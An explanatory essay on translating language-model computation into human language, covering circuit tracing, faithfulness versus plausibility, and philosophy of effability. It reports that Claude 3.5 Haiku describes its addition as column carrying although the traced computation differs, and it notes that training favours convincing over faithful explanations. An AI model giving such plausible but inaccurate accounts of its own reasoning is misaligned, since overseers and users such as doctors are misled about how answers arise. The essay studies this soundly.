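# Putting machine reasoning into human language: what can be translated and how it is misread

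## What is being put into words

An AI system computes with numbers, but people who want to know why it gave a particular answer usually want the reason in words. Those words come from the system itself, from a researcher who has looked inside it, or from another AI system that writes captions for the numbers. How well human language can express what the system computed, and how readers interpret the result, are questions for the philosophy of language as much as for computer science. They also matter in practice, because people act on explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a doctor who accepts a system's account of a diagnosis without checking it. If the account misstates how the system reached the diagnosis, the patient may get the wrong treatment.

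The debate centres on language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it.

### From tokens to activations and back

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer the model calculates a fresh list for every token, drawing on the lists that the previous layer produced for that token and for the tokens before it. The list that the model holds for one token at one layer is an activation. The formula for this step in *Latent Debate* (2025), a study of how models reach yes-or-no decisions, is short:

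$$h_n^{(l)} = f\left(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_n^{(l-1)}\right)$$

Here $h_n^{(l)}$ is the activation for the $n$th token at layer $l$, and $f$ is a calculation whose details come from training. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main ingredients of $f$. Attention moves information from one token's position to another's, and small networks called multi-layer perceptrons process the information within each position.

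After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. An answer of several hundred tokens takes several hundred runs.

The people who run a model can print out every one of these numbers. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that the full calculation is as complete a program of the model's behaviour as anyone could hope for, and that researchers still don't count having it as understanding the model. The numbers come without labels, and researchers can't simply name the model's neurons (the units inside those small networks) one by one, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Part of the reason seems to be that a model represents more concepts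 than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons.

### Three things called "the model's reasoning"

People who talk about a model's reasoning may mean the computation itself, which turns tokens into activations and then into the next token. This computation is arithmetic and isn't in English or any other human language.

They may also mean text that the model writes about its own answer. Some of this text, called written reasoning or chain of thought, comes before the answer. Some comes afterwards, when a user asks how the model got there. Every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so steps written before an answer can help to produce it, while an explanation written afterwards can't have helped.

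Or they may mean text about the computation from another source, such as a research paper, a label on a diagram, or the output of a verbalizer, which is a language model that describes another model's activations in words.

Even text that precedes an answer may contribute less than its content suggests. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, distinguishes the meaning of the written steps from the extra computation the model gets by writing them. On some tasks, researchers have replaced part of the intermediate text with meaningless strings and kept much of the improvement, so a model that answers better after written reasoning hasn't necessarily used what the text says. Wang proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers should study activations by default and treat the written steps as a partial interface to them, with exceptions for tasks that force a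 model to go through explicit steps. Wang concedes that few existing studies separate these factors cleanly.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024, adds two-digit numbers. Their method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They trained a stand-in for part of the model, with 30 million units called features, of which only a couple of hundred are active on a typical token. A feature often responds to one recognizable thing, so a person can name it by looking at the inputs that activate it. For addition, the team ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers between 0 and 99, plotted which sums activated each feature, and traced which features feed into which.

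For 36 + 59, the trace splits into parallel routes. Some features approximate the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. Others use only the last digits, so a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, much like an entry in a memorized addition table. The routes join close to the output and give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

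The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This method, which children learn at school, differs from the one in the trace.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the trace by suppressing features in the original model and observing the effect on the others. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit route collapsed but the rough-size route stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the ones digit that 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the rough-size features left the last-digit route intact. Column addition can't be separated this way, because the tens digit depends on the 1 carried from the ones column. However, the reasoning that explains the 8 in 98 also predicts that suppressing "ends in 9" should produce 92, and the model answered 91. The team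 advises against reading much into such number patterns.

With the example in hand, it is possible to sort sentences by their subject.

| Sentence | Writer | What the sentence is about |
|---|---|---|
| I added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The computation, which it gets wrong |
| One route found the rough size while another found the last digit. | Lindsey and colleagues | The computation, as the stand-in shows it |
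| Asked for its method, the model gave the school one. | Anyone who reads the chat | The text that the model wrote |
| The diagram of the routes leaves out many features. | Anyone who compares the diagram with the full trace | The text that researchers wrote |

A reporter who writes that "the model carried the 1" is presenting a line from the model's text as a fact about its computation. The mistake is easy to make because the model's sentence is phrased like a first-hand report.

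Lindsey and colleagues trace the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, where people carry the 1. It learned to do sums separately, as training adjusted its internal numbers until the answers came out right, without drawing on any human description of the method. On this account, the model's explanation does not describe the routes it used.

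The evidence has limits that affect how far it generalizes. The team says its traces give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it has tried, and that the published cases are the successes. The stand-in reproduces the original imperfectly, and the method doesn't show why attention moves information where it does. A trace without carrying is therefore good evidence against carrying, but doesn't quite rule it out.

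### Faithful and plausible

An account is faithful if it matches what the system computed, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two, and that this is dangerous because a judge who believes a convincing but false account of how a system predicts reoffending may be worse off than a judge with no account.

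The model's account of carrying the 1 is plausible but, judging by the trace, unfaithful. An account is faithful if it matches how the system works, and plausible if its audience finds it convincing. The same account would be faithful if it described a program that does add by columns, and readers would find it just as convincing.

Checking the answers wouldn't expose the problem. A common test of an explanation is whether someone who followed it would arrive at the model's output. Someone who follows the school method gets 95, and will match Claude 3.5 Haiku on every other sum the model gets right.

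An account can also be faithful without being plausible. A printout of every activation behind the answer 95 would be completely faithful, but nobody could follow it well enough to be convinced. The account with parallel routes is readable, but a teacher might mark it down if a pupil gave it as their working.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings can't measure faithfulness, because anyone able to tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation's usefulness doesn't measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who trusted the nicer-looking highlights would get better at spotting the model's mistakes, even though the highlights wouldn't reflect how the model decided.

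Training also favours convincing explanations over faithful ones. Agarwal and colleagues argue that models learn to sound convincing from the wide range of human writing in their training data and from human feedback, which trains them towards the responses people prefer. No equivalent process corrects unfaithful explanations, because nobody has a set of true explanations to check them against.

Researchers fall back on indirect tests, such as altering the question or cutting the written reasoning short to see whether the answer changes. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their verdicts vary across tasks and models; *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral-style treatment of the subject, still counts the measurement of faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a strictly faithful interpretation will ever turn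 up, and ask for degrees of faithfulness instead: faithful enough, for this model, on this kind of input. (The word has a rival use as well. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes, some work on AI errors calls an output faithful when it sticks to what the user supplied, which is a different matter.)

### Translating, explaining and summarizing

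"Putting reasoning into words" can mean several jobs, and an account that does one of them well may do another badly.

To translate an activation is to say in words what it carries, with as little loss as possible. A natural check is to try to rebuild the activation from the words. The training method in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this, scoring a description by how closely a second model can reconstruct the original activation from the description alone. By that standard, a label like "the sum ends in 5" is an incomplete translation, because the activation carries much more than that. Lindsey and colleagues call such labels very rough.

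To explain the answer 95 is to say what made the model produce it. An explanation can leave out nearly everything the activations carry, as long as it identifies what made the difference. The way to check it is to intervene in the model, as Ameisen and colleagues did when they suppressed features. "The sum ends in 5" does much better as an explanation, because it names something the answer depended on.

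Summarizing shortens an account for a reader who doesn't need all of it, and the losses add up quickly. The researchers' trace for a prompt can have millions of links. They prune it, typically cutting the number of features and other elements by a factor of ten, which loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the trace accounts for. What remains often still has tens of thousands of links. They then group features by hand into a diagram. For 36 + 59, the diagram in *Circuit Tracing* has three routes: one for the last digit, one for moderately precise size and one for rough size. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the version for the general public, describes two, which is a fair summary for most purposes but would mislead a reader who took it for a count of the parts.

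Other researchers have described similar arithmetic in different terms. Ameisen and colleagues cite one group that describes a "bag of heuristics", many rough rules whose effects add up, and another that describes a "Clock" algorithm, which handles numbers as positions on several repeating cycles. Ameisen and colleagues regard both as broadly compatible with the routes they describe themselves. The three descriptions may be different wordings of one fact, or partial accounts of something that no wording captures. Which interpretation one accepts depends on how well one thinks language can describe machine reasoning.

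One view is that human language can express machine reasoning, perhaps with new words for concepts that people have not yet needed to name. Another is that some machine reasoning cannot be expressed in human language, whatever words people add. A third is that different translations can fit the same computation equally well, so none is uniquely correct.

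## The view that human language is enough, with new words where needed

Long before language models existed, philosophers of language asked whether people can put every thought into words. Some answered that they can, and their reasons are the best support for the idea that people can say anything a machine can think. But they mostly had human thinkers in mind, so each reason needs checking before anyone applies it to a machine.

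### A sentence for every thought

In the 1970s the American philosopher Jerrold Katz proposed the principle of effability. Enos (2022), in *Philosophy and Translatability*, a dissertation on the debate that followed, explains it as the claim that every natural language has at least one sentence for every proposition. A proposition is what a statement claims, the thing that is true or false, so "snow is white" and its French translation express the same one. If Katz is right, every sentence in one language has a counterpart with the same meaning in every other. (The reverse doesn't follow, because all languages might share the same gaps.)

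The counterpart can be clumsy. The linguist Roman Jakobson, who reached a similar conclusion in 1959, gave examples from Chukchi, a language of north-eastern Siberia, where a screw became a "rotating nail" and chalk became "writing soap". Katz thought such a phrase should always be available because word meanings break down into basic features, much as speech sounds break down into features such as "nasal". His entry for "chase" lists activity, physical, movement, fast, following something, and the purpose of catching it. A language with words for the features can describe any concept that combines them, and speakers can add words for features that have none.

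Katz offered little direct evidence for such a large claim. He observed that speakers nearly always find the words they need, and that when they don't, they blame themselves rather than the language. He thought it natural that human thought and human language should fit each other. He also held that anyone who says language has a limit should give an example of something it can't express. The linguist Edward Keenan rejected the first point because people often fail to say what they mean, and Katz had not shown that the fault is always theirs. Keenan added that formal languages certainly have limits. Propositional logic, which covers "and", "or" and "not", can't represent an argument that depends on the meanings of "all" and "some".

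People disagree about whether anyone has produced the example Katz asked for. *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning*, a short online essay, defends effability as a hypothesis that nobody can prove but that a single counterexample would refute, and says every attempt so far has failed. Enos is less confident. The linguist Amy Rose Deal reported that Nez Perce, an indigenous language of North America, has no way of expressing "must", and Enos thinks such cases severely damage Katz's exact formulation, though a slightly weaker one may survive. Deal at first argued against Katz but later accepted a version of translatability.

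Another objection is that a language has only as many sentences as there are whole numbers, and there are more facts about the real numbers than that, so some facts have no sentence. Katz replied that propositions are the meanings of sentences, and are different from facts. Enos finds the result odd because it seems to make some facts about numbers unthinkable. The objection doesn't apply to machines, because a computer stores each number to a fixed precision. One layer of a given model therefore has a finite number of possible activations for a token, and English could have a sentence for each. But the existence of such a sentence guarantees very little, because it might only list the numbers.

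Katz held that minds greater than ours could use English or French to express propositions that no human can grasp. This is consistent with his principle, which concerns languages and not their speakers. A sentence with many nested clauses is still English even if no reader can understand it. Enos points out that Katz's reasons don't support his claim about greater minds, since a natural fit between human thought and human language is no reason to expect human language to fit superhuman thought. If Katz was right anyway, an AI system could in principle write out its reasoning in correct English that nobody could follow.

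The American philosopher John Searle proposed the principle of expressibility in 1969, which holds that whatever can be meant can be said. Navarro-Reyes (2009), in *Can We Say What We Mean?*, stresses that the word "can" allows for meanings a speaker cannot yet express. The speaker's language may lack a suitable expression, or the speaker may not know it, but speakers can learn and communities can extend their languages. Searle accepted that there may be limits in practice but denied that they are necessary.

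Navarro-Reyes explains why the principle looks impossible to refute. A critic would have to identify some content that nobody could ever state, but the critic couldn't tell anyone what it was without stating it, so it would no longer be a counterexample.

With machines, however, the critic can refer to a content without stating it. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game whose 37th move surprised top players. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a general pattern in the position, which people have yet to understand, may have prompted the move. The critic can call this "whatever AlphaGo detected before move 37". Somebody may state it one day, but the critic can doubt that without contradicting himself.

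### Davidson's argument about evidence

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, made a similar but more careful argument. He criticized the popular idea that different peoples, or scientists of different eras, may organize the world with systems of concepts so unlike that nobody can translate between them. He noticed that writers who believe this tend to undermine it. Benjamin Lee Whorf, for instance, argued that Hopi and English could not be matched up, and then used English to convey what Hopi sentences mean.

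Davidson starts from the idea that people whose languages translate into each other share a system of concepts. A wholly alien system would therefore need a language from which nobody could translate any significant range of sentences. He doubts that anyone could recognize it as a language, because speaking involves many detailed beliefs and intentions, and it's hard to attribute beliefs that detailed to a creature without being able to translate what it says. Relying on an interpreter doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that English speakers can translate Saturnian, and that Saturnians say they can translate Plutonian, which no English speaker can. The English speakers have to rely on their own translation of the Saturnians' claim. If it implies that the noises from Pluto are an untranslatable language, they have reason to wonder whether they translated the claim correctly.

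Believers in alien concepts therefore need a way to tell that something is a language without translating it. Davidson found two proposals. The first is that a language is whatever organizes the world or experience. But organizing something means arranging the separate things in it. Someone can organize a closet by arranging its shoes and shirts, but would be baffled if told to organize the closet itself and leave the shoes and shirts alone. If an alien language sorts things that we can also pick out, it already has a good deal in common with ours.

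On the other proposal, a language or theory fits the evidence. Davidson takes "the evidence" to mean all possible evidence, past, present and future, and argues that a theory that fits all of it is simply true. An alien system of concepts would therefore be largely true but not translatable.

The last step is to ask whether anyone understands "true" apart from translation. Davidson relies here on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required that a theory of truth for a language yield, for each of its sentences, a statement of the form:

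$$s \text{ is true if and only if } p$$

Here $s$ names the sentence and $p$ gives its translation into the language of the theory. An example of such a statement for German, written in English, is that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Without a translation, there is nothing to put in place of $p$. Davidson concludes that "true but untranslatable" doesn't describe anything people could test for.

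Partial failures of translation are different, because we can make sense of a local failure when we can translate most of the rest. Even then, Davidson says, an interpreter has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl (both are types of two-masted sailing boat), the most likely explanation is that he uses the word differently. The evidence doesn't settle whether the difference is in concepts or in beliefs.

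Davidson's interpreter matches a speaker's sentence to the conditions that hold when the speaker accepts it. Researchers do something similar when they label a model's features by the inputs that activate them. Their method works when a feature corresponds to a distinction that the researcher also makes. Otherwise, the researcher gets no label and can't easily tell whether the feature represents an alien concept or has no tidy meaning.

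Davidson's argument is of limited use in a case about machines, because he wrote about speakers, who hold sentences true, and it isn't obvious that a layer of activations holds anything true. If nobody could interpret the activations, his reasoning would count against calling them a language, but engineers would still not know how the system produced good answers. Davidson also didn't say that English can express every thought. He thought that if it makes no sense to say that people have different conceptual schemes, it makes no sense to say that they all share one either.

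Critics also dispute the step from languages to concepts. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) uses Davidson's own work to argue that he equivocates when he moves from "there are no untranslatable languages" to "there are no alternative conceptual schemes". Thomas Nagel objects more broadly that what exists may go beyond anything people could have evidence for.

### The argument from origin

Unlike a Plutonian, a language model learned from text that people wrote. To predict that text well, it has to track distinctions that the writers drew, such as those between past and present or praise and sarcasm. Its concepts therefore come from human ones, and human words ought to fit them. If so, people and models also share the large background that Davidson thought people need to make sense of a local failure of translation.

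The argument is a good reason to expect overlap, but it overstates how much training determines. Training adjusts a model towards the right next token, whatever distinctions the model uses to predict it. Claude 3.5 Haiku can repeat the school method for addition but, judging by its trace, adds in another way. That method can still be described in ordinary English, with phrases such as "roughly 92" and "ends in 5", so the trace doesn't count against the view that language is enough.

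A shared word can also hide a difference in meaning. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites an image classifier that used the label "wolf" for pictures with snow in the background. It describes the same problem between people. A follower of Aristotle and a follower of Newton could both talk about "motion" while one meant changes of quality and the other meant the flight of projectiles. English can describe the classifier's mistake, but people may not look for it when the label is familiar.

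Hewitt and colleagues discuss a related argument, that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models grow. The overlap does seem to have grown, since earlier systems could barely write a coherent paragraph and later ones write poetry and code. Hewitt and colleagues reply that language models still change their answers drastically when someone changes one meaningless word in a prompt, for reasons that people can't follow. They also expect superhuman systems to widen the gap, and mention AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Of this evidence, only the sensitivity to meaningless words bears on the argument from origin, because the language models learned by predicting human prose and AlphaGo and AlphaFold did not.

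### Where existing vocabulary fails

Hewitt and colleagues agree with much of Katz's view. They accept that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing words, if the description can be as long and cumbersome as necessary, but they deny that this makes existing vocabulary enough for understanding AI.

Hewitt and colleagues picture two overlapping sets, $H$ for the concepts that humans have and $M$ for those that machines have. $H - M$ contains the concepts that only humans have, and $M - H$ those that only machines have, which would include whatever AlphaGo detected before move 37. Both have the concepts in $H \cap M$, but Hewitt and colleagues expect that even these would differ on close inspection. They present this picture as a premise, not a finding, so their argument is only as strong as the evidence that human and machine concepts differ.

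On this view, understanding AI is a matter of communication, and the first difficulty is choosing how much detail to communicate. Nobody has a word for the exact position of the chairs around a particular table, because nobody would use it twice. The word "thing" is so general that it tells the listener almost nothing. Likewise, a machine's full calculation is too detailed to reuse, while the remark that AlphaZero, a chess program, doesn't mind giving up pieces for a better position is too vague to help anyone predict or control it.

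Hewitt and colleagues don't think there is one right level of detail. They suggest relying on ordinary language use to select it, since a new word survives only if it is general enough for people to keep using and specific enough to be informative. Both the fairly precise "doomscroll" and the vague "vibe" have survived. They apply the same reasoning to researchers who want complete detail. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, but the map hasn't been enough to understand the worm.

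The second difficulty is that researchers like to find human-looking things in machines. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity tracked fairly well whether a sentence was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would write its concept as $\text{sentiment}_M$. The subscript, short for "machine", marks this as a new word for something that overlaps with human sentiment but probably differs from it in ways nobody has worked out yet.

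The device is sensible and takes little effort, but Davidson's paper gives a reason to doubt that it will do much by itself. He imagines a minister of scientific language who makes people stop talking about emotions and talk about bodily states instead. For all the minister knows, people may mean exactly the same thing by the new phrases as they did by the old ones. A reader who sees $\text{sentiment}_M$ may likewise just think "sentiment". An invented word with no English in it would avoid that, but it would give the reader no hint of its meaning.

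### What a long description costs

Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if existing vocabulary can always supply a description. Their example is the word "house". Without it, people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they would also lose "houseboat" and "courthouse". A paragraph of description can't combine with other words in a phrase the way a short word can.

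Enos gives a similar example from ordinary translation. The French "tu" means "you" and also indicates the speaker's social relationship to the person addressed. English speakers can explain that in a sentence or two, but replacing "tu" with the explanation hardly produces an equivalent English sentence.

Descriptions quickly get longer when machine concepts depend on one another. Suppose one concept takes 50 words to describe, and five of those words stand for other machine concepts the reader doesn't have. If those five also take 50 words each, replacing them with their descriptions brings the total to 45 + 5 × 50 = 295 words. If each of the five depends on five more, the total is 45 + 5 × 295 = 1,520 words, and one more level brings it to 7,645.

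Names don't shorten the first reading. In the 1,520-word case, the reader would need a glossary of 31 entries at 50 words each, or 1,550 words in all. Names save words later, when a concept recurs and takes one word instead of several hundred. This is why Hewitt and colleagues insist that new words be reusable, and why it isn't worth naming something that happens once in one model.

None of this refutes Katz. A 7,645-word description is still English, and he attributed failures to process long or complicated sentences to the limits of speakers. Searle could similarly call the reader's difficulty a contingent fact. But a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis has those limits too, and a description that nobody can finish is about as useful to that doctor as a printout of the activations. So Hewitt and colleagues have the stronger argument on the practical question.

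### Learning a word without translating it

A new word may be short for a description, as "house" is for anyone who has read a definition of one. But people can also learn a word from examples and use, and a word learned this way may have no adequate description in the words they already had.

Thomas Kuhn, the American historian of science, thought that scientific revolutions produce words of this kind. In the late 1960s and 1970s he compared scientists on either side of a revolution to members of different language communities who have to become translators, a metaphor that *Kuhn on Translation* (2024) examines. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983) he distinguished more sharply between translating a language and learning it, and argued that someone who succeeds in learning a language may not be able to translate it.

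Kuhn needed the distinction because he had called some pairs of theories incommensurable, meaning that the terms of one have no exact translation in the other. Hilary Putnam objected that it was incoherent to call Galileo's notions incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length.

Sankey (1991), in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*, defends Kuhn by distinguishing translation from understanding. Translation is a relation between two languages, and it succeeds if the second language has the means to express the same meaning. Understanding is a relation between a person and a language. Children learn their first language without translating it from anything, and a bilingual speaker doesn't translate one language into the other to understand it. A person can therefore understand a term that can't be expressed in her other language.

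Before the theory of oxygen, for example, chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and spoke of "dephlogisticated air" where a modern chemist would speak, roughly, of oxygen. Sankey holds that the old terms have no exact translation into the newer theory. A student can still learn them by learning how the old theory works, with plenty of help from ordinary English. Translation fails only for a small set of technical terms within a language that users of both theories share.

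This fits the amended view, because people might be able to learn to use a machine concept even if it were impossible to paraphrase. However, Sankey also points out that if a language may add any new word, it can express anything that any other language can, and he calls that concession entirely trivial. The claim that human language is enough "with new words where needed" is trivial too unless people can learn what the new words mean.

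It's less clear that people could learn a machine's terms the way they learn a language. A child learns from speakers who use the words, respond and correct mistakes. A researcher studying a feature can look at the inputs that activate it and suppress it to see what changes. This provides a fair amount of evidence, but it isn't much like a conversation. Much also depends on whether the concept is close enough to familiar ones for English to help explain it, as it does for a student learning about phlogiston.

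### Whether a name brings understanding

Hewitt and colleagues say that a machine-only concept presents two problems. People have no short way to refer to it, and they don't yet understand it. A new word solves the first problem. For the second, they borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied what learners can do with help that they can't yet do alone. They say a useful new word refers to a concept that people don't yet understand but could learn with help.

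A name may be a useful start even before it has a clear meaning. Rane and colleagues describe a theory by the developmental psychologist Susan Carey in which children first learn words as placeholders and gradually give them meaning, largely by analogy. A label such as $\text{sentiment}_M$ could work the same way for researchers if someone goes on to work out its meaning.

Hewitt and colleagues propose to judge progress by whether people can use the new words. Suppose $\text{good}_M$ stands for a model's concept of a good answer, which matches the human concept except that it favors longer answers. A user could ask for an answer that is $\text{good}_M$ but short, and check whether a good short answer comes back. Hewitt and colleagues tried training words of this kind into a small model as a proof of concept. A word that passes the test gives people some control over the model, but they may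 still not know what concept the word stands for in the model. Hewitt and colleagues also say that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness.

How far people can extend their understanding in this way depends on who is learning. The best case Hewitt and colleagues cite is an experiment in which four chess players, all winners of world titles, learned concepts from AlphaZero. If a concept were too hard even for players like these, people could still coin a word for it and use it in sentences, but they would know no more about the concept than they learn from a phrase like "whatever AlphaGo detected before move 37".

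## The view that some machine reasoning is beyond human expression

People can use a phrase like "whatever AlphaGo detected before move 37" to talk about a machine's reasons while they try to work them out. Some philosophers think that people could never grasp certain truths, however long they tried, because human minds are the wrong kind. Most of these philosophers wrote about reality in general, not about AI. But if they are right, an AI system might one day reason with such truths, and no human would ever understand its reasons.

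### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel made a well-known case that some truths are beyond human understanding. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) reconstructs it. Nagel considers people who have the mental age of a nine-year-old all their lives and never understand some things that other adults do. He then imagines beings as far above ordinary adults in mental ability as ordinary adults are above these people. Those beings might well understand truths that no ordinary adult could.

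Nagel was arguing against Davidson, who had claimed that calling something "true but untranslatable" makes no sense. Nagel called that position a form of idealism because he took it to limit what exists to what people could conceive. He thought general words such as "exists" and "true" apply to more than people could ever describe in detail.

Edward finds the reply unconvincing because Davidson based his view on Tarski's account of truth, which Nagel never discusses. Edward also thinks Davidson could accept Nagel's higher beings. In Edward's example, a child who knows how to play chess watches a player resign. The players explain that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they demonstrate on the board. The child can't follow the explanation, despite having every concept in it, such as "king" and "move". In the same way, everything the higher beings say might translate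 into English that English speakers can't understand, a possibility Katz had also allowed for.

### McGinn's closed minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave an exact definition of a permanent limit on understanding in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind $M$ is cognitively closed to a property $P$ if the ways $M$ forms concepts can't lead to a grasp of $P$. A monkey may understand things that a rat can't, and people understand things that a monkey can't, such as what an electron is. McGinn stresses that electrons are just as real even though monkeys can't conceive of them.

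He believed he had found such a case in humans. He argued that some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces consciousness, but that people can't form a concept of that property. Introspection reveals conscious experience but not how it depends on the brain, and he thought that studying the brain wouldn't reveal the property either. He admitted that the long history of failed attempts to explain consciousness suggests this conclusion but hardly proves it.

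To apply the definition to AI, someone would need similar reasons to think that humans have no way to grasp a machine's concept. That would be hard to show at present, because researchers are far from exhausting what they can learn by experimenting on AI systems. They can rerun a system as often as they like, record every number it computes, and change one part to see what happens, which nobody can do with a living brain.

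### Why expect a perfect fit?

Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, offers further reasons to believe in truths that people can't represent. Human minds evolved to deal with fairly stable, medium-sized objects, so it would be surprising if they could represent everything, and physicists have already found that very small things are quite different. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is but not that Greece has an economic crisis, and humans presumably have limits too.

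Hofweber also points out that what exists is different from what people can represent. An exact match between the two would need an explanation, and at first he finds no good one. Later, however, he argues that all these reasons for believing in ineffable truths depend on a hidden assumption that may well be false, and that without it there may be none.

The argument about matching is stronger for a system like AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, than for language models, whose training on human writing would explain a fairly close match.

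### Three limits

People who say that something can't be put into words may mean any of the following:

- No sentence in any human language states it, and extra time or memory wouldn't help. Hofweber calls this completely ineffable.
- A sentence states it but is too long for anyone to take in. Hofweber's example is the exact distance between every two grains of sand on Earth. With about $10^{24}$ grains there are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ distances. Anyone could state one of them, but nobody could live long enough to state them all.
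- People can read the sentence but lack some of the concepts. Someone who has never studied physics can read a sentence about electron spin aloud without knowing what it means.

Nagel's nine-year-olds and McGinn's monkeys lack the necessary concepts, but Edward's young chess player has them, and the explanation is short by adult standards. Edward doesn't say what holds the child back, but the case is perhaps closest to a sentence that is too long for a particular reader, since each step is easy and the difficulty comes from putting them together.

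The distinction matters because a summary or a computer may help with reasoning that is too long to follow, and teaching may help with missing concepts, but none of these will help if no sentence can express the reasoning.

### Yampolskiy on advanced AI

Yampolskiy (2019) applies the pessimistic view to machines in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*. He claims that advanced AI systems won't be able to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people won't understand some of the accurate explanations they receive. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation of it. These definitions overlap almost entirely, because an accurate explanation that no human could understand isn't comprehensible.

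His main example is a system that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to grant a mortgage. A list of all hundred, with every weight in the network, would be accurate but useless. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts would be easy to follow, but the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

The dilemma arises only if explanations must be completely accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed judging faithfulness by degree instead, and by that standard the short explanation may be good enough. The bank can vary the other 98 facts and see how often the decision changes. If it rarely changes, the applicant has learned most of what she needs to know, but if it changes often, the bank should mention more facts.

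Yampolskiy also argues mathematically, treating an explanation as a lossless compression of the model and its data. There are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter strings, even counting the empty one, so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter string. The same is true at any length, so some strings can't be shortened without loss. But this doesn't show that any real AI decision is like that, and an explanation can leave out whatever made no difference to the outcome.

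Yampolskiy also draws on the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that some true statements about numbers can't be proved within a given formal system. He matches decisions to such statements and explanations to proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the matching doesn't preserve what the decisions are about. Another problem is that he treats an explanation as a proof that the decision was correct. In his example, a chess program justifies giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. The proof explains why the move was good, but the program may have chosen it for some other reason. A record of the program's actual steps always exists because the computation was finite, but people may not be able to read it all.

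### Proofs that nobody can read through

Mathematicians have argued about records like this since the 1970s. The four-colour theorem is the claim that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to more cases than a person could check by hand and having a computer check them.

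The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. They had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could read through and check it. Nobody had surveyed this one in full, so confidence in the theorem rested partly on evidence that the computer had worked properly, as confidence in an experiment rests partly on the equipment. Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof.

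Whoever is right, the problem was only length. A mathematician could understand any single case and why checking all of them would be enough. Georges Gonthier later verified the theorem with a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step. This gave mathematicians less reason to worry about errors, but it didn't make the proof easier to read.

AI systems may be harder to understand than this proof. Yampolskiy observes that engineers could in principle convert any neural network into a huge tree of "if" statements, which people could read without understanding. Appel and Haken could explain what the cases in their proof were for because they had planned it, but nobody planned the tree's branches, so researchers would have to find any overall strategy themselves.

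### How much a short description can carry

Length also matters when people describe a single activation. Suppose that a description may have up to 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. (Anthropic's natural language autoencoders keep their descriptions under 500 tokens.) Information theorists measure capacity in bits, where one bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. Choosing one token out of 100,000 takes about 16.6 bits, so the whole description carries at most

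$$500 \times \log_2(100{,}000) \approx 8{,}300 \text{ bits.}$$

Real English carries much less, because most strings of 500 tokens are nonsense.

An activation made up of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up

$$4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536 \text{ bits,}$$

which is about eight times as much. There are far more possible activations than possible descriptions, so if every pattern of bits could occur, many activations would have to share a description. Nobody could then recover the exact activation from the words alone. One short description may therefore lose something.

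This limit applies to short descriptions, not to language in general. About 3,950 tokens could hold all 65,536 bits. That is the length of a long magazine article, although a text that dense would look like code.

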